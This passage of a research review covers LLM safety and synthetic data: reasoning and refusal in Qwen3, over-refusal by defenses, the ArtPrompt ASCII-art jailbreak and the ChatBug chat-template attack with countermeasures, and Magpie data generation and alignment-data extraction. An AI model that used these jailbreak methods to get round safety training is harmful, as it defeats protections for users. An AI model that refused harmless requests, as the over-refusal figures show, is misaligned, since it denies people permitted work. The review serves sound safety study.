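Qwen3 models can answer with or without a reasoning trace, so they are convenient for repeating the comparison, but the results conflict. In *SafeRBench*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning made the smallest and largest Qwen3 models more harmful and the mid-sized ones safer. But *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) found more harmful answers with reasoning at every size tested, and *Beyond SFT* (2025) found the same for the mid-sized Qwen3-8B. The choice of requests may matter, since *When Models Outthink Their Safety* used disguised requests from WildJailbreak, while Gao and colleagues used harmful questions sorted by severity.

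Gao and colleagues also criticized SafeChain's method of labeling a whole trace safe or unsafe, because it doesn't show where the reasoning went wrong. They had GPT-4o label each trace piece by piece. Across 19 models, the share of harmful material in the traces had a correlation of 0.92 with the harmfulness of the answers (1 would be perfect), which supports the link that SafeChain found.

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) present the most direct challenge to the idea that reasoning decides whether a model refuses. They studied four open models: Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. A simple classifier, given a model's internal activations at the first token of its reasoning trace, could predict with 76% to 88% accuracy whether the model would refuse. Once the first fifth of a trace was fixed, different continuations nearly always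 led to the same decision. Some traces swung between refusing and complying, but 71% to 92% of these swings had no significant effect on the final response.

So turning reasoning off changed much less than ZeroThink had in the R1 models. The models made the same decision on 70% to 97% of requests with reasoning on or off. Three of them tended to comply more with both harmful and harmless requests when they reasoned, while GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more.

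The SafeChain study measured safety only on harmful requests, so it did not measure how far ZeroThink or the training set increased over-refusal. Ri and colleagues measured harmful compliance and over-refusal for nine later defenses, and none reduced both on any of the four models. One of them was ThinkSafe, which reuses SafeChain's requests but has each model write its own traces. On Qwen3-8B, it cut compliance with harmful requests from 87% to 31% but raised refusals of harmless ones from 6% to 45%.

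### Reading ASCII art

ASCII art is pictures made of typed characters, including large letters built from smaller symbols. A person sees the letter, but a language model receives only a sequence of tokens. In *ArtPrompt*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark called the Vision-in-Text Challenge to measure how well models can read such letters. One part has 8,424 single letters and digits drawn in 234 fonts, and the other has 8,000 sequences of two to four characters in ten fonts.

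GPT-4 did best but read only 25.19% of the single characters and 3.26% of the sequences. The first version of the paper, from February 2024, and the June revision both report these figures. GPT-3.5, Gemini, Claude 2 and Llama 2 all read less than 14% of single characters and less than 1% of sequences. Giving the models solved examples or asking them to reason step by step helped only slightly.

Models can follow a request without reliably reading the hidden word, because the rest of the sentence often suggests what it is. Replacing revealing words with ASCII art produced extremely harmful responses 52% of the time on average across the five models, compared with 28% for the next-best attack. Of three defenses, rewording the request helped most, but it only lowered the average to 39%. A filter for unnatural text lowered it to 50%, and splitting the text into tokens differently left it at 52%.

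Teaching a model to read ASCII art made it only a little safer. Fine-tuning on part of the benchmark raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on single characters from 10% to 72%, but the share of extremely harmful responses fell only from 72% to 64%. A model that recognizes a word won't necessarily refuse the request, and recognizing the word may even help it comply.

Later research suggests that the weakness persisted into 2025. *ArtPerception* (2025) found that newer open models still read ASCII-art text unreliably, with accuracy that varied by font. *ASCIIBench* (2025) tests models up to GPT-5-mini on pictures rather than letters, using 5,135 drawings in 752 categories. Neither paper tested the leading models of late 2026, which may read ASCII art much better.

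### Safety training and the chat template

ArtPrompt changes what the user writes, but refusals also depend on the chat template used in safety training, and users who control the raw input don't have to follow that template. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2024) found in *ChatBug* that departing from the template weakened refusals in all eight models they tested, including commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

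They tried three countermeasures on Vicuna. Self-Reminder adds a standing instruction to behave responsibly. They ran SafeDecoding with its default settings. Adversarial training fine-tunes the model on examples of the attacks, and they did this with 5 or 20 passes through the data. The table shows the range of success rates for four attacks, measured with Llama Guard 2.

| Countermeasure | Attack success rate | MT-Bench score |
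|---|---|---|
| None | 38–89% | 6.28 |
| Self-Reminder | 3–86% | 6.07 |
| SafeDecoding | 3–90% | 5.93 |
| Adversarial training, 5 passes | 3–33% | 6.15 |
| Adversarial training, 20 passes | 0–6% | 6.02 |

SafeDecoding reliably stopped only one of the four attacks, and the others still succeeded at least 55% of the time. It also reduced helpfulness more than any other countermeasure, lowering the MT-Bench score by 0.35, compared with 0.07 for Vicuna in the original SafeDecoding experiments.

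Jiang and colleagues call the loss of helpfulness from adversarial training significant, but the 20-pass version lost less helpfulness than SafeDecoding and gave much better protection. They tested it on new examples of the attacks used in its training, so its resistance to other departures from the template is unknown.

A company that runs a model as an online service can also remove part of the weakness by applying the template itself. Jiang and colleagues couldn't test altered templates on Gemini or Claude because those services didn't let customers change the markers. They expected that separate classifiers could catch harmful responses, but warned that these can slow the service and block harmless requests.

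## Making training data with language models

*ChatBug* showed that models refuse less reliably when the input departs from the chat template. *Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) departs from the template in a different way to make synthetic data, which is training data written by a model instead of by people. Meta released the weights of its Llama 3 models in 2024 but kept their instruction-tuning data private, and *Magpie* used the models to write a substitute.

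### How Magpie works

The model receives only the marker that opens the user's turn. It writes a plausible request, such as "What material should I use to build a nest?", and then an end marker. The software puts this request into a complete template, and the same model answers it. The request and the answer form one training example.

The software draws the request's tokens at random, so repeated runs give different requests. More randomness made the requests more varied and harder but slightly lowered their quality. For the answers, Xu and colleagues used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, because they reasoned that such tokens are more likely to come from the model's training data.

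Llama 3 can write requests because a request followed the opening marker in its fine-tuning examples. Magpie works even when developers leave the request out of the error calculation during fine-tuning, as they often do, so that the model practices writing only answers. Xu and colleagues suggested that models implicitly memorize what requests look like, but left the question to later research.

Xu and colleagues made 3 million examples, called Magpie-Air, with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 assistant, and 1 million, called Magpie-Pro, with the 70-billion-parameter one. They estimate that rented computing cost $0.12 per 1,000 examples for Magpie-Air and $1.10 for Magpie-Pro, which comes to about $360 and $1,100 for the full sets.

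They selected 300,000 examples from each set. The smaller Llama model rated the requests, and the software dropped poor ones and duplicates. A reward model, which scores answers by how much people would probably like them, helped remove bad answers. They kept the remaining examples that had the longest answers.

### How good the data were

Xu and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3 8B on these examples and compared it with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the assistant Meta built from the same base. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a GPT-4 judge prefers a model's answers to those of GPT-4 Turbo, correcting for the judge's preference for long answers. Arena-Hard makes a similar comparison on harder requests, against an older GPT-4. GSM8K consists of school math problems.

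| Data used to fine-tune the base model | Examples | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraChat (synthetic) | 208,000 | 8.3% | 3.6% | 50.6% |
| WildChat (real conversations) | 652,000 | 14.6% | 8.7% | 48.8% |
| OpenHermes 2.5 (mixed sources) | 1 million | 12.9% | 8.2% | 67.0% |
| Magpie-Air, filtered | 300,000 | 22.7% | 14.9% | 52.2% |
| Magpie-Pro, filtered | 300,000 | 25.1% | 18.9% | 47.9% |
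| Meta's own data | Over 10 million | 22.9% | 20.6% | 71.7% |

The model trained on Magpie-Pro slightly beat Meta's assistant on AlpacaEval 2 and came close on Arena-Hard, with less than 3% as many examples. This comparison makes Magpie look better than it is, because the models that wrote its 300,000 examples had already gone through Meta's training. Those examples probably carried over some of the benefit of Meta's 10 million.

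Meta's assistant had also gone through preference training. Xu and colleagues added a similar stage to the Magpie-Pro model, using the best and worst of five answers to each of 100,000 requests. The model then scored 50.1% on AlpacaEval 2, level with GPT-4 Turbo.

Magpie also did much better than Self-Instruct, an older method that shows a model some human-written requests and asks it to write more. Training on 100,000 examples generated by the same Llama model led to a score of 20.2% on AlpacaEval 2 with Magpie and 7.2% with Self-Instruct. Self-Instruct's requests were less varied because they mostly followed the patterns of the human-written ones.

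Magpie's main weakness was math and reasoning, because few of its requests involved either. Xu and colleagues put a standing instruction before the user's turn telling the model it was, for example, a math assistant, and the model then wrote math requests. Adding 150,000 examples of math, coding and reasoning raised the Magpie-Pro model's GSM8K score from 47.9% to 63.1%, still below the 71.7% scored by Meta's model.

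Llama Guard 2 flagged less than 1% of either full set as potentially harmful. Most of the flagged examples contained specialized advice, such as medical, legal or financial advice. In Magpie-Air, it flagged about 0.9%, or some 26,000 examples.

On the TrustLLM benchmark, the Magpie-Pro model refused 80% of jailbreaks and Meta's assistant refused 93%, while their over-refusal rates were almost the same. The Magpie-Pro data contained so few harmful requests that the model probably had few refusals to learn from. Filtering may have removed some of those refusals, since Xu and colleagues list refusals among the low-quality answers that reward scores can screen out.

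### Do models repeat their own training data?

In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) studied the question about memorization that Magpie had left open. They used OLMo 2, a model whose developers published its training data. They prompted it a million times with the opening of its chat template and compared each output with its 939,000 instruction-tuning examples.

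The researchers found almost no copies when they compared the texts character by character. They then used an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. By this measure, they estimated that at least ten times as many results matched a training example. In one case, OLMo 2 wrote a multiple-choice question with the same equation as a training example but different wrong options. The similarity was 0.99 by meaning and 0.70 by characters.

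A high similarity score doesn't prove copying, because many school math questions resemble each other and the researchers chose the cutoff for a match by hand. The model's texts had an average similarity of 0.857 to their closest training example even without the user marker, and 0.892 with it.

Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning, reproduced some of its training questions word for word, which is harder to explain as coincidence. The training rewarded correct answers and didn't directly teach the model to predict the questions, yet it made the model more likely to generate many of them. That fits Xu and colleagues' guess that models memorize requests even when the training target is the answer.

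Barbero and colleagues also fine-tuned a smaller OLMo 2 base model on about 930,000 extracted examples. The resulting model matched one trained on the original data on most benchmarks, but scored 50% instead of 66% on following precise instructions. Magpie's stated aim was to create public data, but these results suggest that it also recovers some private data. The method needs control over the template, so it doesn't directly work on services that apply the template themselves.

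### Choosing a teacher

Magpie's experiments suggested that the choice of teacher, the model that writes the answers, matters in unexpected ways. Without filtering, 300,000 examples from the 70-billion-parameter Llama model worked no better than 300,000 from the 8-billion-parameter one, with AlpacaEval 2 scores of 21.7% and 22.0%. When Qwen2-7B, a model of similar ability, replaced the smaller Llama in answering the filtered Magpie-Air requests, the score fell by about a third, from 22.7% to 15.0%, though Xu and colleagues called the loss slight.

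*Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) then compared 20 teacher models from seven families. In the main tests, the teachers answered the same 100,000 Magpie requests, and the researchers fine-tuned five base models of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters on each teacher's answers. They scored each fine-tuned model by averaging its AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard results.

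Larger teacher models often produced worse students than smaller teachers from the same family. Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters beat the 27-billion version for almost every student, Llama 3.1 70B beat 405B, and Qwen2.5 7B beat 32B. However, Qwen2.5 72B was one of the two best teachers overall. Students also tended to do better with a teacher from their own family.

In a separate test with a mixed set of requests, GPT-4's student scored lowest, at 5.7, compared with 14.9 for Gemma 2 9B's student and 16.2 for Qwen2.5 72B's. Xu and colleagues suspect that GPT-4's shorter answers hurt its student's score with the judges. If so, the low score reflects the benchmarks more than GPT-4's quality as a teacher.

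Their explanation for the reversals is compatibility: a college textbook may be excellent and still be too hard for a primary school pupil. They therefore proposed a measure, the compatibility-adjusted reward, for choosing a teacher without training a student on each one's answers:

$$\text{CAR} = \frac{r}{1 + \beta L}$$

Here $r$ is the average score that a reward model gives the teacher's answers, and $L$ is the student's average error in predicting those answers before fine-tuning. The constant $\beta$ sets the weight given to this error, and Xu and colleagues used 3. Suppose a large teacher's answers have a reward of 10 and an error of 1.0, and a smaller teacher's have 9 and 0.8. The large teacher scores $10/4 = 2.50$ and the smaller one scores $9/3.4 = 2.65$, which is higher despite its lower reward.

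The evidence for the measure is weaker than the evidence for the reversals. The measure's ranking of the teachers had an average correlation of 0.889 with their actual ranking, where 1 would be perfect. The best reward model, which scores only the quality of the answers, did nearly as well at 0.871, and most of the difference came from one of the five students.

Compatibility would also explain why the traces R1 generated for SafeChain suited R1 models better than Qwen3 models. The study of teacher models covered only general requests, and Xu and colleagues left open whether its findings extend to math and complex reasoning.

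### Programming questions that come with tests

Software can check the answer to a programming question by running it. In *KodCode* (2025), Xu, Liu and colleagues built a set of 447,000 examples, each with a question, a solution and tests for the solution.

The questions came from 12 sources. For simple questions, the researchers extended Magpie by writing the start of the user's message, such as "Write a Python function that", and letting a coding model finish it. GPT-4o wrote harder questions modeled on programming contests, and others came from standard algorithms and the documentation of Python libraries. At this stage, the researchers removed more than a quarter of the material, including near-duplicates.

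GPT-4o then wrote a solution and a set of tests for each question, and the software ran them. An example stayed in the set only if the solution passed and the tests exercised every branch of the code, such as both outcomes of each "if" statement. A question that failed got up to ten attempts, each with a new solution and new tests, because a faulty test could reject every correct solution. Five attempts instead of one raised the average pass rate by more than 20 percentage points, and ten added another 4. Without the extra attempts, the set would have lost many of its hardest questions.

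This process produced 279,000 verified examples. Another 168,000 came from rewriting questions as partly written functions for the model to complete, while keeping the same solutions and tests.

A wrong solution can pass its tests because the same model writes both. Suppose a question asks for the second-largest distinct number in a list, and GPT-4o overlooks the word "distinct". For the list 5, 5, 3, its solution returns 5 and its test also expects 5, although the correct answer is 3. Tests that cover every branch wouldn't catch this error, because coverage only measures which code ran.

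To estimate how often this happens, Xu and colleagues applied the process to benchmark questions that already had reliable tests:

| Benchmark | Questions | Passed GPT-4o's tests | Of those, also passed the benchmark's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP (simple) | 90 | 80 | 78 |
| LiveCodeBench (harder) | 381 | 190 | 189 |

The MBPP figure excludes failures that a manual review attributed to ambiguous questions. Error rates of 0.5% to 2.5% would mean roughly 1,500 to 7,000 wrong solutions among the 279,000. The actual number could be higher, because questions written by a model may be less clear than those in an established benchmark. *CodeScaler* (2026), which used KodCode as training data, rates KodCode's process as less robust than that of rStar-Coder, a dataset that accepts tests on which several solutions agree. But requiring agreement tends to eliminate the most difficult tests.

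To make fine-tuning data, the researchers had DeepSeek-R1 answer each question three times and selected responses that passed the tests. Models trained on these responses beat Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and R1-70B on most of the coding benchmarks. Some of the gain probably comes from using R1 as the teacher. *SecPI* (2026), by other researchers, selected 1,327 of the questions whose solutions could contain a vulnerability and used them to train models to write secure code.

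### Answer checking, tool use and agent safety

In math, automatic checkers often reject correct answers written in an unexpected form, so a model in reinforcement learning misses rewards it should get. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, found that 38.5% of the answers a common rule-based checker marked wrong were correct, and trained a small model to recheck rejected answers. Using this model added 6% to the cost of training and raised one model's average score on four math benchmarks from 51.8% to 54.5%, mainly through gains on a benchmark they had built from hard-to-check answers.

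In *TOUCAN*, Xu, Meza Soria and colleagues (2025) introduce a dataset of the same name for training agents to use tools. They had models write tasks for 495 real tool servers and recorded 1.5 million examples of models handling such tasks, with responses from the actual tools. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B on this data raised its score on BFCL V3, a test of tool use, from 61.7% to 70.5%, about the same as GPT-4.5 Preview.

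Xu also co-authored *Building a Foundational Guardrail for General Agentic Systems via Synthetic Data* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2025), which applies synthetic data to agent safety, where real examples of harmful behavior are scarce. The team used a model to insert labeled risks into harmless plans, then trained another model on the results to flag dangerous plans before an agent carries them out.
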